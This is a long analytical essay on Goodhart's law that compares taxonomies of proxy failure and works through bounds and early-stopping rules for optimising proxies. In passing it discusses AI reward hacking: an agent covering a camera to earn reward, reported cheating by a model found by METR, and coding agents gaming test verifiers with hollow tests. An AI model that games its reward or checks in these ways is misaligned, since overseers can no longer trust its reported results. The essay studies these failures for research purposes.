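Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, ask what a designer should do if applicants' responses may improve their outcomes but there are no data on outcomes after applicants respond. They assume that anyone who changes their features gets the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features all along. They estimate this chance from old data and train a rule that accounts for the expected improvement.

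They tested the method on four real datasets and a synthetic one. The outcomes after a response were again simulated. The table shows the results for two of the real datasets.

| Data | Rule | People who responded | Of these, improved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (HELOC) | ignores responses | 141 | 35 | 38.9% |
| Credit (HELOC) | assumes pure gaming | 44 | 17 | 32.5% |
| Credit (HELOC) | allows for improvement | 92 | 47 | 22.0% |
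| Income (ACS) | ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Income (ACS) | assumes pure gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Income (ACS) | allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The new method had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. The exception was Adult, another income dataset, where its error was 15.8 per cent, compared with 15.5 for the rule that assumes pure gaming. On the same data, the rule that ignores responses had an error of 62.4 per cent but led 153 people to improve, compared with 104 under the new method. The most accurate rule therefore does not always lead the most people to improve.

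The main assumption excludes the clearest kind of gaming, because it implies that a child whose parents fill the attic with books becomes as likely to succeed as one who grew up with books. Shrivastava and colleagues count people who respond without improving as manipulators, but in their model a response can never lower anyone's chances of success. They leave it to future work to develop causal models that separate gaming from improvement.

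They also prove that, under their assumptions, a designer who cannot estimate the effect of responses will make no more errors with the best rule for pure gaming than with the best rule for people who don't respond. Suppose that applicants' chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each applicant will raise their recorded chance by up to 0.2 to get accepted. A lender that expected no response would set the cut-off at 0.5, and one that expected pure gaming would set it at 0.7.

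| Cut-off | Error if responses are pure gaming | Error if responses really raise the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 23% |

The stricter cut-off is better in both columns, so this lender doesn't need to know which kind of response to expect. If it also cared about the applicants' costs, it would need to know, because those costs are entirely wasted in the first column.

### Remedies and the arrows they weaken

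Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses several ways to make gaming harder, including secrecy, randomisation, using several metrics and choosing metrics afterwards. In the college example, they act on different parts of this graph:

```
rule → applicant's choice → study → understanding (goal)
                            study → coursework mark → reward
       applicant's choice → cramming → test mark → reward
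```

The table assumes separate costs and applicants who maximise their expected reward minus their costs.

| Remedy | Arrow it weakens | Study | Cramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.25 | 1 |
| Secret rule, applicants know the goal | rule → choice | 0.25 | 0 |
| Secret rule, applicants know nothing | rule → choice | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides which mark counts | both marks → reward | 0.125 | 0.5 |
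| Half the test's weight goes to an interview that rewards study | test mark → reward | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The college ignores the test afterwards in four cases out of five | rule → choice, test mark → reward | 0.25 | 0.2 |

Keeping the metric secret prevents applicants from aiming at it, but this helps the goal only if they know what the college wants and expect studying to earn them as much as before. Manheim warns that applicants can work out the metric from who gets rewarded, and that people who run the system may leak it. Writing new test questions every year restores some of the secrecy, though applicants who know the usual type of question still have an advantage. Hardt and colleagues note that regulations sometimes require transparency.

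Randomisation leaves the rule public but makes each mark less likely to count. In the example it halves both study and cramming, so applicants waste less effort but also learn less. It would work better if the coin flip could remove only the test. Manheim notes that people may find random rewards unfair or lose motivation. But the college can also use randomisation as an experiment, assigning different metrics to different groups at random to find out which metric improves understanding.

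Adding an interview is the only remedy in the table that increases study, because it moves weight from the test to a measure that responds to study. If the cramming that raises the test mark also raised the interview score, the weight on cramming would be back at 1 and the interview would change nothing. Manheim makes the same point about adding tests in more subjects, which does not help if pupils cheat on all of them. More metrics also make a system harder to understand, both for honest applicants and for those who want to exploit it.

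When the college chooses its metrics after applicants have acted, the first causal arrow reverses. The applicants' behaviour influences the rule, and the rule influences their behaviour only through what they expect it to be. The college can ignore marks that seem to come from cramming, and applicants who foresee this cram less. But choosing afterwards gives the decision-maker discretion, which can lead to favouritism, and it delays the reward. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the metric undecided, such as the weights, and letting someone with no direct involvement choose it.

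A fifth option is to reward applicants for reaching a standard instead of for every extra point. If the college gives a reward of 0.5 for a rise of 0.5 and nothing beyond that, the easiest way to reach the standard is 0.1 units of study and 0.4 of cramming. Applicants do less in total but still cram four times as much as they study, because the standard changes neither the relative effort the two activities require nor their relative weights.

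All these remedies leave the arrow from cramming to the test mark in place. To weaken it, the college needs a test that people cannot prepare for without learning the subject. Manheim recommends imagining how people might game a metric before introducing it. For the college, this means looking for everything that raises a mark with less effort than studying.

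## How rival classifications sort the six cases

An applicant who crams for a test gets a better mark without understanding more. In Garrabrant's classification, this failure is adversarial because applicants have aims of their own. Under Fronsdal's formula, it is tampering. In a third scheme, Justin Shovelain's, it comes from a missing arrow in the college's causal graph. The labels differ because Garrabrant mostly classifies failures by what somebody did to the proxy, Fronsdal by how the proxy and goal respond, and Shovelain by what the decision-maker got wrong.

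### What each scheme does well

Garrabrant's four kinds of failure can be told apart without a formula for the goal. A failure is causal if it would disappear when someone selected a case that already had a high proxy value instead of raising the value. It is extremal if it would disappear were the proxy and goal jointly normal, and adversarial if it depends on other people knowing the proxy. If none of these applies, it is regressional. The remedy depends on the kind of failure. A company with a noisy test should still hire the top scorer, but a developer whose reward model scores long answers higher should stop optimising early.

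*A Model of Goodhart's Law* keeps the regressional and extremal kinds as faults in the proxy's design. It replaces the causal kind with tampering, where the agent changes the relation between proxy and goal, and generalization, where something outside the agent changes it. Fronsdal calls these four the mechanisms and treats how they come into play as a separate question. The effect is naive if the agent is only trying to raise the proxy, and adversarial if the agent exploits a mechanism to pursue another goal V that conflicts with G. The main advantage of this scheme is that efficiency is a number, so a developer who can measure the goal on a small sample can calculate efficiency during training and may see it fall while the goal is still rising.

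Shovelain's scheme, as Mateusz explains it in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts failures by which part of a structural causal model the decision-maker gets wrong: the arrows (structure), the functions, or the distributions of the random terms. Drugs against amyloid plaques may rest on a structural error, since the plaques could be a symptom of Alzheimer's disease rather than a cause. Keeping small children away from allergens was a functional error, because it had the opposite of the intended effect. Planners who underestimate how often very severe accidents happen make an error about randomness.

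Each error can arise in three ways. The model may have been wrong from the start (a learning failure), it may have become outdated (a transfer failure), or the decision-maker's own action may have made it wrong (a non-interference failure). For a school that wants to improve understanding and measures it by marks, the nine combinations could look like this:

| | Wrong from the start | Outdated | Upset by the school's own action |
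|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Homework seems to help, but able pupils simply do more of it | Pupils now get their homework from a website | The school starts grading homework, so pupils copy it |
| Function | The school assumes that the tenth hour of teaching helps as much as the first | A worse textbook makes every hour less useful | Extra hours tire the pupils, so they learn less in each |
| Randomness | The school underestimates the part luck plays in marks | New examiners mark less consistently | Higher stakes make pupils nervous, so luck matters more |

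The strongest argument for this scheme is that it is complete. Two people who agree on the arrows, the functions and the distributions must also agree on the average result of every intervention, so if a prediction is wrong on average, at least one of the three was wrong. Garrabrant never claimed that his list of kinds was complete, and said there were "(at least) four".

### The six cases side by side

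The table applies each scheme's definitions to one example of each case.

| Case | Garrabrant | Fronsdal | Shovelain | Collapse | Overestimate | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company hires the top scorer | regressional | regressional | randomness, learning | partial | 2.29 | 0.95 | none |
| A language model writes 600-word answers | extremal | extremal | function, learning | yes, the relation reverses | 24.7 | 9 | 4.7 |
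| Somebody turns a barometer's needle to 2 | causal | tampering | structure, learning | yes | 1.6 | 1.6 | none |
| An agent covers the camera | causal | tampering | structure, interference | yes | 0.5 | 0.45 | none |
| A central bank announces 10 per cent money growth | causal or adversarial | tampering | structure, interference | no | 3 | 0 | none |
| A college rewards coursework and a test | adversarial | tampering | structure, interference | no | 1 | 0.31 | none |

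The figures assume that the company treats the score as the ability itself, that the person with the barometer could have waited for a day with a reading of 2, and that the agent had not guarded the diamond before. The bank cares only about output and chooses among announced targets. The college could have spent the same money on rewarding only study.

Fronsdal and Shovelain group the last four cases together, in each of which an action has an effect along a path that the decision-maker left out. Garrabrant's kinds separate them by who acts, which matters for the remedy. "Tampering" is an odd word for a central bank meeting its own target, but the formula fits because raising the target raises money growth and leaves output unchanged.

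The bank is also the hardest case to place among Garrabrant's kinds. By his test it is causal, because picking a year under the old policy when money growth happened to be 10 per cent gives output well above normal on average, but setting money growth to 10 per cent does not. Yet Garrabrant considers the adversarial kind the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The firms are hardly adversaries, because they gain nothing from high money growth and only want to predict it. But they fit Manheim and Garrabrant's wider definition, which requires only that an agent with different goals causes the collapse.

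The agent that covers the camera has been given even more labels. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* treats tampering as causal failure, with the graph G → M ← W, where W is whatever the agent interferes with. Gao and colleagues call the failure adversarial when a model actively manipulates its proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore adversarial, causal or tampering, depending on the classification used.

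The correlation between proxy and goal does not weaken in the last two rows. Firms follow the bank's announcement, so output varies only with the bank's small misses, and all the college's applicants add the same amount to their marks and their understanding. If "collapse" meant only a weaker correlation, Manheim and Garrabrant's definition would exclude the example closest to Goodhart's own, so it makes more sense for the word to also cover cases where the old line for predicting the goal from the proxy no longer fits. The definition Mateusz uses requires regret, so the bank's case meets it only if the bank minds the extra inflation.

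None of the labels determines the outcomes. Turning a barometer's needle is harmless, while high heels injure basketball players, and both failures are causal.

### Failure without misunderstanding

According to Mateusz, "All Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding" the causal relations between the action, the goal and the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal failure requires neither uncertainty nor a mistaken view of the relationships. One way to test these claims is to imagine a decision-maker who knows the whole causal model and chooses the action a* with the highest expected goal value:

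E[G | do(a*)] ≥ E[G | do(a)] for every available action a

By construction, no other action would have been better on average, so there is no regret. The decision-maker predicts E[G | do(a*)] and on average gets it, so there is no overestimate. If doing nothing is one of the options, there is no harm. But the inequality does not involve the proxy, so it cannot rule out collapse.

A farmer has fields with a soil moisture of 4, 6, 8 or 10, in equal numbers. Up to a moisture of 10, yield equals moisture plus a random error, and beyond 10 it falls. A sensor in each field also shows the moisture plus a random error, unrelated to the first. If both errors have a variance of 1, sensor readings and yields have a correlation of 0.83. The farmer knows all this, and knows how much rain fell on each field, so she waters every field up to exactly 10. The average yield rises from 7 to 10, the highest possible.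 Readings and yields now differ between fields only because of the two errors, so the optimal watering has reduced their correlation to 0.

Strict selection can have the same result. For the company's test, a formula by Majka and El-Mhamdi gives a correlation of about 1.41/m among applicants who score above a high cut-off m, while their average ability is about m/2. At a cut-off of 10, the correlation is about 0.14, but the people selected are extraordinarily able.

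The two sides therefore mostly disagree about which outcome the name should apply to. Mateusz comes close to saying this in a footnote, which defines a Goodhart "problem" as the collapse of the correlation between the intervention variable and the target, and a Goodhart "failure" as a problem that nobody has addressed. By these definitions the farmer has a problem but no failure, and her problem did not come from any misunderstanding. The principle would be right, or nearly right, if it were about failures.

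It would still need two qualifications. The first concerns the definition of a failure, which is that the change in the goal disappoints the decision-maker, who then sees that a different action would have been better. Taken literally, that definition often applies to a company that understands its test perfectly. The company expects an ability of 2.29 from the top scorer, but more than a third of the time, through bad luck, the new employee turns out worse than it would have expected the runner-up to be. The principle holds only for averages, and only in comparison with what the company could have known when it chose.

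The second is that someone can know the model and still be unable to work out the best action. The Jury in Hardt and colleagues' game knows everybody's costs but may be unable to compute a near-optimal rule. Mateusz accepts computational limits as a source of failure but does not separate them from ignorance, arguing that knowledge comes from inference anyway. The difference matters to a designer because more data would help with ignorance but not with an intractable calculation.

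The word "causal" is also confusing, because Shovelain uses it for failures that are mistakes about the graph, while Manheim uses it for failures that result from an action. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* states that a mistaken causal structure can lead to regressional or extremal failure, and adds that "This is not causal Goodhart".

Shovelain and Manheim touched on this difference when they discussed each other's diagrams. Manheim thought that Shovelain's parent, child, sibling and disconnected proxies closely resembled the three causal effects in his paper with Garrabrant. Shovelain replied that he had come up with his diagrams after a talk on Garrabrant's kinds of failure in late 2019 and had only recently seen the paper. He considered his own diagrams more fundamental, saying that they show how a proxy relates to its target and how people confuse one relation with another, while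 the paper's diagrams show how an action breaks a relation.

They are more fundamental in the sense that a graph has to exist before anyone can act on it, but they predict less because they don't show where someone acts. A barometer is a sibling of the weather whether somebody turns the needle or changes the air pressure, but only changing the air pressure improves the weather. Manheim and Garrabrant include this information by marking the node on which the regulator acts. Shovelain's later scheme also includes it, by giving the action its own variable.

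### Noise as a random term or an arrow

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional failure, the metric is the goal plus a normally distributed random term. Mateusz objects that the noise cannot be a random term, because nothing in a causal model affects its random terms, but optimisation seems to affect the noise. On this view, a model of regressional failure needs an arrow from the action to the measurement that bypasses the goal.

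Both descriptions can be right, because they belong to different models. The first describes applicants:

```
ability (G) → score (M) ← luck (X)
```

The graph doesn't include the company. When the company picks the top scorer, it selects someone who had good luck without changing anyone's luck. The graph needs no extra arrow to show this, so the objection is too strong.

The second model describes the position the company has to fill:

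```
choice of applicant → ability of the person hired → score
choice of applicant → luck of the person hired → score
```

Choosing someone else would change the luck of the person hired, and the path that bypasses the goal exists in this case. Gao and colleagues similarly observe in a footnote that noise is correlated with the sum of signal and noise, even when signal and noise have no causal relation.

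Noise and cramming are different kinds of failure, as a second test shows. The top scorer of 1,000 applicants has an average score of 4.58, but would average 2.29 on a fresh test with new luck. Applicants who crammed would keep their extra point on a second test of the same type. For regressional failure, Garrabrant advises choosing by one proxy and estimating the result with another whose error is independent. This works for luck but fails for cramming unless cramming is useless on the second test.

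If regressional failure meant an action that affects the measurement both through the goal and by a path that bypasses it, the college's scoring rule would be the standard example, since it encourages both studying and cramming. Ordinary noise fits better under randomness. Mateusz points out that misestimating additive noise on the target is fairly harmless because it does not change which action is best. The same is true of the company's test if every score is equally noisy.

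Fronsdal's condition for regressional failure, an efficiency below 1, depends on the same choice of model. Fronsdal averages over the environment before comparing the two gradients. If the company adjusts the hours of training it gives its staff, and luck in the test doesn't depend on training, luck drops out of the average and efficiency is 1, so the textbook case M = G + X doesn't count as regressional. It counts only if adjusting the parameters also changes the luck the company gets, as choosing a different applicant does.

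### Whether adversaries need a category

Fronsdal removed the adversarial kind from the list of mechanisms because an adversary can use any of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant had already conceded part of this, writing that other agents produce effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Garrabrant defines the adversarial kind by agents and the others by statistics, which makes it hard to show that they don't overlap. In reply, Manheim went further than in the paper with Garrabrant, saying that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure that results from misaligned goals or poor coordination.

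This seems right about the graph, since cramming is a second cause of the test mark, just as temperature can be a second cause of a barometer's reading. But applicants cram in response to the college's rule and stop if the college keeps the rule secret, whereas temperature affects a barometer no matter who knows about it. A designer therefore has to ask both how the relation broke and why somebody broke it. Fronsdal's division into mechanisms and effects allows for both questions.

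The dividing line between the effects is less successful, because it excludes two cases that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as central examples of the adversarial kind. An effect is adversarial only if the cosine between the gradients of the agent's own goal V and of G is negative. The college applicants want marks at little effort. At the start, an hour of study and an hour of cramming attract them equally, so the gradient of V is (1, 1), while that of G is (1, 0). The cosine is 0.71, which makes the applicants naive. The recruiter who secretly favours a political party isn't adversarial either, because party membership has nothing to do with ability.

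Fronsdal lists distinguishing naive from adversarial effects as an open problem. One night's behaviour may not be enough to tell them apart, because an agent that covers the camera to get its reward does the same thing that night as one that covers it to steal the diamond later.

Shovelain's scheme has no separate category for adversaries. Mateusz treats adversarial failure as a transfer failure, in which the environment changes between learning and acting. That fits a swindler who would have turned up anyway. But applicants cram because the college published its rule, so the college's own action made its model inaccurate, and this failure belongs under interference. In discussing randomness, Mateusz also mentions noise that an adversary has selected. Adversarial failures therefore fall into several of the nine boxes, much as Fronsdal would expect.

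"Adversarial" is also too narrow a name for what can go wrong among several agents. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists accidental steering, coordination failures, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing or filtering, and goal co-option or hacking. Manheim also counts tragedies of the commons among the multi-agent failures, and these need no opponent, because everyone loses when everyone overuses a shared resource. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists five such failures. Its author meant the list to be complete and free of overlaps but was not sure that it is either.

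### Overlaps and gaps

The categories overlap most plainly in Fronsdal's conditions. A failure is regressional if efficiency is below 1 and extremal if it is below 0, so every extremal failure is also regressional. Limiting the regressional kind to values from 0 up to 1 would separate the two at any given moment, but a single training run could still pass from one to the other. This happened in Fronsdal's small neural network, trained on ten data points. The angle between the gradients for the training data and the test data began below 90 degrees, passed 90 after ten rounds of training and then stayed close to it. Restricting the regressional range would also not separate either kind from tampering. For example, the college's rule has an efficiency of 0.71 and also meets the tampering condition, because applicants can cram.

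Garrabrant accepts that nobody can separate regressional from extremal failure completely, because some noise is always present. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* expresses uncertainty about where to draw the line. It uses "regressional" for the gap between the true goal and the best proxy of a chosen type. The straight line that predicts quality from answer length is the best proxy of its type, so by this definition its failure at 600 words would be regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification makes the same failure a clear case of model insufficiency, and so extremal.

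The definitions have drifted in later use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under optimisation, which is true of most of the kinds, and extremal failure as harm beyond some threshold, which describes an outcome. Its examples of extremal and causal failure are nearly the same behaviour: in the first, a coding agent meets a demand for test coverage with tests that check nothing, and in the second, a language model writes passing unit tests without the work that normally makes tests a sign of good code. The paper also counts 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal, on the grounds that the agents satisfied the verifier "to the point of pathology". But passing a check is an ordinary value of the proxy, and by Garrabrant's test many of these runs would probably be causal.

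Shovelain's three errors are mutually exclusive only once the modeller has chosen how to write the model. Suppose the luck in a test has a standard deviation of 3 but the company believes it is 1. The company is wrong about randomness if it writes luck as a random term with its own spread, but wrong about the function if it writes luck as a multiple of a standard normal variable, because the multiple should be 3. Similarly, a missing arrow is equivalent to a function that ignores one of its inputs. Mateusz partly solves this by putting the three errors in order and classifying a mistake by the first step that went wrong.

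Under that order, failures through interference are all structural errors, because an action cannot change a complete causal diagram. If an action seems to change a function or a distribution, the diagram was missing an arrow from the action. The cases of tired pupils, nervous pupils and pupils who copy their homework therefore belong to the same category, and three of the nine boxes merge into one.

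The schemes also have different gaps. A scale that reads 2 kg too high causes an overestimate with an efficiency of 1, so none of Fronsdal's conditions for a faulty proxy covers it. It isn't one of Garrabrant's kinds either, because the bias was there before anybody optimised. Shovelain's scheme covers it as an error of function. But that scheme takes the target as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes about what one values, which Shovelain listed in earlier work with Jeremy Gillen. For example, someone who pursues money when they want both money and free time could have a perfect causal model of money and still regret the result.

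Only Garrabrant's scheme has no category for the maze in which the cheese moves after training, and the omission is probably deliberate. All his categories require optimisation to cause the failure, and the cheese moves whatever the agent has learned. Fronsdal classifies the maze under generalization, and Shovelain classifies it as a transfer failure. Including the maze makes both schemes more useful to a developer who wants to know everything that could go wrong. But they are too broad as accounts of Goodhart's law, because a forecast that nobody had acted on would have failed in the same way.

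## Bounds on loss while the proxy is being optimised

A developer who knows which kind of failure to expect still has to decide, at each point in training, whether another step on the proxy will raise the goal. Positive efficiency guarantees that the goal will rise only if the step is short enough. A longer step can overshoot because the goal's gradient changes along the way.

### How long a step can be

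Let C limit the goal's curvature, so that its gradient changes by at most C for each unit of distance. Any step s then satisfies the standard smoothness inequality:

G(θ + s) ≥ G(θ) + ∇G · s − (C/2)‖s‖²

The second term on the right is what the goal would gain if its gradient stayed the same, and the third is the most that curvature can take away. Gradient ascent on the proxy takes the step s = α∇M, where α is the step size. Substituting this and dividing by α‖∇M‖‖∇G‖ shows that the goal is certain to rise if

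efficiency > (αC/2) × ‖∇M‖ / ‖∇G‖

With a step size of 0.1, C = 2 and gradients of equal length, efficiency must exceed 0.1, so the gradients can be up to 84 degrees apart.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* contains a theorem of the same form, but with αC in place of αC/2. In the example, this allows an angle of only 78 degrees. The theorem is correct but stricter than necessary, because Fronsdal's proof takes the goal's gradient at one unknown point on the step and assumes that the gradient has already changed there as much as it could over the whole step. The average change along the step is at most half of that.

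The post also writes the update rule as θ − α∇M, which is the rule for minimising a loss, but the theorem and its proof are about ascent. As stated, the theorem requires its condition to hold at every θ. This is impossible for a goal with a peak, because the goal's gradient is zero there, so the condition works better as a test of each step.

### Near the top of the proxy

Suppose a baker adjusts a cake recipe by the scores of a tasting panel. Let x be extra sugar and y extra baking time. The panel likes the cake best at x = 10 and y = 0, while customers prefer x = 6 and y = 3:

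M = −½[(x − 10)² + y²]

G = −½[(x − 6)² + (y − 3)²]

Here C is 1. Optimisation starts from the old recipe at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. Each step adds a tenth of the sugar the recipe still lacks compared with the panel's favourite, and doesn't change the baking time.

| Sugar | Length of proxy's gradient | Length of goal's gradient | Angle between them | Largest safe angle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
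| 0 | 10 | 6.7 | 27° | 86° | −22.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 56° | 85° | −6.5 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 81° | 86° | −4.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 90° | 86° | −4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.6 | 124° | 88° | −6.5 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 142° | just under 90° | −12.1 |

The goal peaks at 6 units of sugar. If the baker continues to 10, the regret is 12.5, but there is no harm because the old recipe was even worse.

The condition with αC/2 holds for every step that starts below 5.79. A step from 5.79 lands at 6.21, equally far beyond the peak at 6, so the goal is unchanged. Fronsdal's version holds only for steps that start below 5.56, and a step from 5.56 lands exactly on the peak. This stricter threshold therefore prevents the baker from overshooting, which the looser one allows as long as there is no net loss. A lemma in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) has the same stricter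 limit on the step size, and a step of that size has the largest guaranteed gain.

Near the panel's favourite recipe, the threshold becomes easier to meet because the proxy's gradient shrinks and the steps shrink with it. The guarantee is lost because the angle grows. It grows partly because the two peaks are in different places and partly, according to Fronsdal, because a short gradient changes direction easily. Half a unit of extra baking time turns the panel's gradient by 3 degrees at the start, but by 79 degrees when the sugar is at 9.9.

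Fronsdal gives the same explanation for why his small neural network overfitted its ten training points. The loss on test data fell for about ten epochs (passes through the data) and then rose. Meanwhile, the training gradient shrank towards 0 and the test gradient stayed about 5 in length, so the largest safe angle was close to 90 degrees, just below the actual angle. The experiment supports the theorem's account of when progress on the goal reverses, but it doesn't test the constant, since Fronsdal reports neither the step size nor the curvature.

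### Policies as points in a solid

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, remove curvature from the problem by describing the agent differently. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and chooses among a finite number of actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In place of the policy's parameters they use its occupancy measure, a list of how often the agent takes each action a in each state s, with later times counting for less:

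η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the expected total reward is η · R, the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. This is linear in η, so each reward has a constant gradient and C is 0. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

If the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, a step of any length straight along the proxy raises the goal as long as it stays inside the solid. The goal can start to fall once the agent reaches a face, where some action already has a frequency of zero and the agent can't reduce it further.

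For example, a household robot might have a single state and three actions: vacuuming, mopping and idling. Its occupancy measure is proportional to the share of time it spends on each action. The proxy gives 5 points for vacuuming, 4 for mopping and 0 for idling. One owner's true values for these actions are 4, 5 and 0, and another's are 6, 3 and 0.

| Share of time on vacuuming, mopping, idling | Proxy | Goal of the first owner | Goal of the second owner |
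|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

To compare two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues first remove whatever no policy can change. For the robot this means subtracting the average, which leaves (2, 1, −3) for the proxy and (1, 2, −3) for the first owner. The angle between these is 22 degrees. (An angle of 0 would mean that they rank all policies in the same order.)

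Starting with equal shares of vacuuming, mopping and idling, the robot raises the proxy fastest by replacing idling with vacuuming and mopping in a 2:1 ratio, which benefits both owners. Once no idling is left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing mopping with vacuuming, a direction 79 degrees from its original one. This lowers the first owner's goal from 4.44 to 4, while the second owner's keeps rising.

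The goal can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face, which is 11 degrees here. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a fall, since the second owner's reward is 19 degrees from the proxy and still does not fall. In a larger environment, the path hits one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore bends further and further from the proxy, and the goal becomes more likely to fall.

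### When to stop

Let φ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and β the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. The true reward is then at most β + φ away from that direction. If the sum is no more than 90 degrees, the goal can't fall. If it is more, the goal does fall for at least one reward within the bound, namely the one tilted by φ directly away from the direction of movement. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

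β > 90° − φ

If the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, this means stopping when the direction of improvement makes more than 60 degrees with the proxy. The theorem expresses the same test in terms of the proxy alone:

proxy gained / distance moved < sin φ × ‖R‖

where R is the proxy reward after the subtraction. For the robot, with a bound of 30 degrees, the threshold is 1.87. The proxy gains 3.74 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so the robot stops when it has given up idling. This saves the first owner 0.44 points and costs the second 1.33. Nobody who sees only the proxy can tell which owner the robot has.

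The theorem is stated for φ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. The pseudocode for the rule also has its inequality reversed, so a literal implementation would not take the first step from the interior.

Karwowski and colleagues also give a method that searches all policies, not just those along one path, for the one that does best under the least favourable reward within φ. For the robot, it finds the same point, 5/9 vacuuming and 4/9 mopping.

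Their bound on the regret is less useful. For rewards of length 1 it is

D − L cos φ

where D is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures and L is the distance from the start. For the robot and its first owner, with the actual angle of 22 degrees, the bound is 3.8 points after rescaling, while the real regret at the stopping point is 0.56. The proof treats the whole distance L as progress straight along the proxy, which is true only up to the first face. In a long, thin solid the bound can fail after that.

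### What stopping cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments. Some were square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, where the agent walks to an exit. Others were grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent next to the cliff slipped half the time. The rest were binary trees and environments of up to 512 states with random transitions. In each environment, they drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward at random. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard.

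The goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure counts any fall from the peak, so it measures a form of regret rather than harm. It also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and one commenter called random sampling "extremely dubious".

In follow-up experiments in random environments, falls were larger when the proxy was further from the truth (a correlation of 0.29), and the peak tended to come earlier. Agents that discounted the future more heavily had slightly smaller falls. The number of states made no detectable difference. The number of actions had a correlation of only −0.06 with the size of the fall, although Karwowski and colleagues call its effect surprisingly significant.

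Early stopping prevented the fall in every case. The next table shows how much true reward it lost compared with optimising to the end. The figures are for training with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and this bonus shrinks as the optimisation gets stronger. A second training method gave averages within about 2 points of these.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
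| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Grid with one cost-free route | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |

On average, continuing to optimise the proxy achieved more of the goal than stopping early in every type of environment. Even among the cases where the goal fell, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted implies that stopping early was better only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst policy and the best. They recommend the stopping rule when avoiding a fall is essential. That seems right, and test conditions were favourable because the rule used the actual angle between the two rewards.

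### What a developer has to know

To check the condition on the step size, a developer needs the goal's gradient and a limit on the goal's curvature. The condition is useful when the developer can estimate the gradient only occasionally, from a small, expensive sample, because a developer who had the exact gradient could follow it and would not need a proxy. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* estimates the gradient this way and selects training examples for which the estimate points in the same direction as the update. This makes the goal more likely to rise but doesn't guarantee it.

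Karwowski's rule needs the occupancy measure and an upper limit on the angle. Setting the limit too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but setting it too low can make the result as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that announced the paper, objects that the bound excludes the real problem by assumption. The commenter argues that approximate proxies are harmless, because maximising a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε loses at most 2ε of the true objective. But in the standard examples, such as Soviet factories that were paid by the number of nails and made tiny useless ones, the proxy stops being even approximately right.

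Such a breakdown can still happen when the angle is small. Suppose the robot has 10,000 actions, of which the proxy scores 5,000 at −1, 4,999 at 1 and one at 2. The owner agrees with every score except the last, because that action burns the house down and is worth −50. The two rewards are only 28 degrees apart, yet a robot that maximises the proxy always takes that action, and the goal falls from about 0 to −50. With a limit of 30 degrees, the robot stops optimising once it no longer takes the actions scored −1, when the goal is at 0.98. It stops there because its next step would be in a direction 89.4 degrees from the proxy.

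The theorem still holds despite the breakdown, but the commenter's worry is justified in practice because the owner has to know the limit. If she checks 100 actions at random, she has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fire. If she misses it, she would find perfect agreement and set the limit at 0, and the robot would carry on under the rule because 89.4 is less than 90.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that optimises the proxy until the rule would stop it, and only then asks for a better proxy with a smaller limit on the angle and continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the limit shrinks to 0. The household robot would need to ask its owner only whether she prefers vacuuming or mopping. The proof assumes a source of increasingly accurate proxies with correct limits, and the researchers did not test the procedure.

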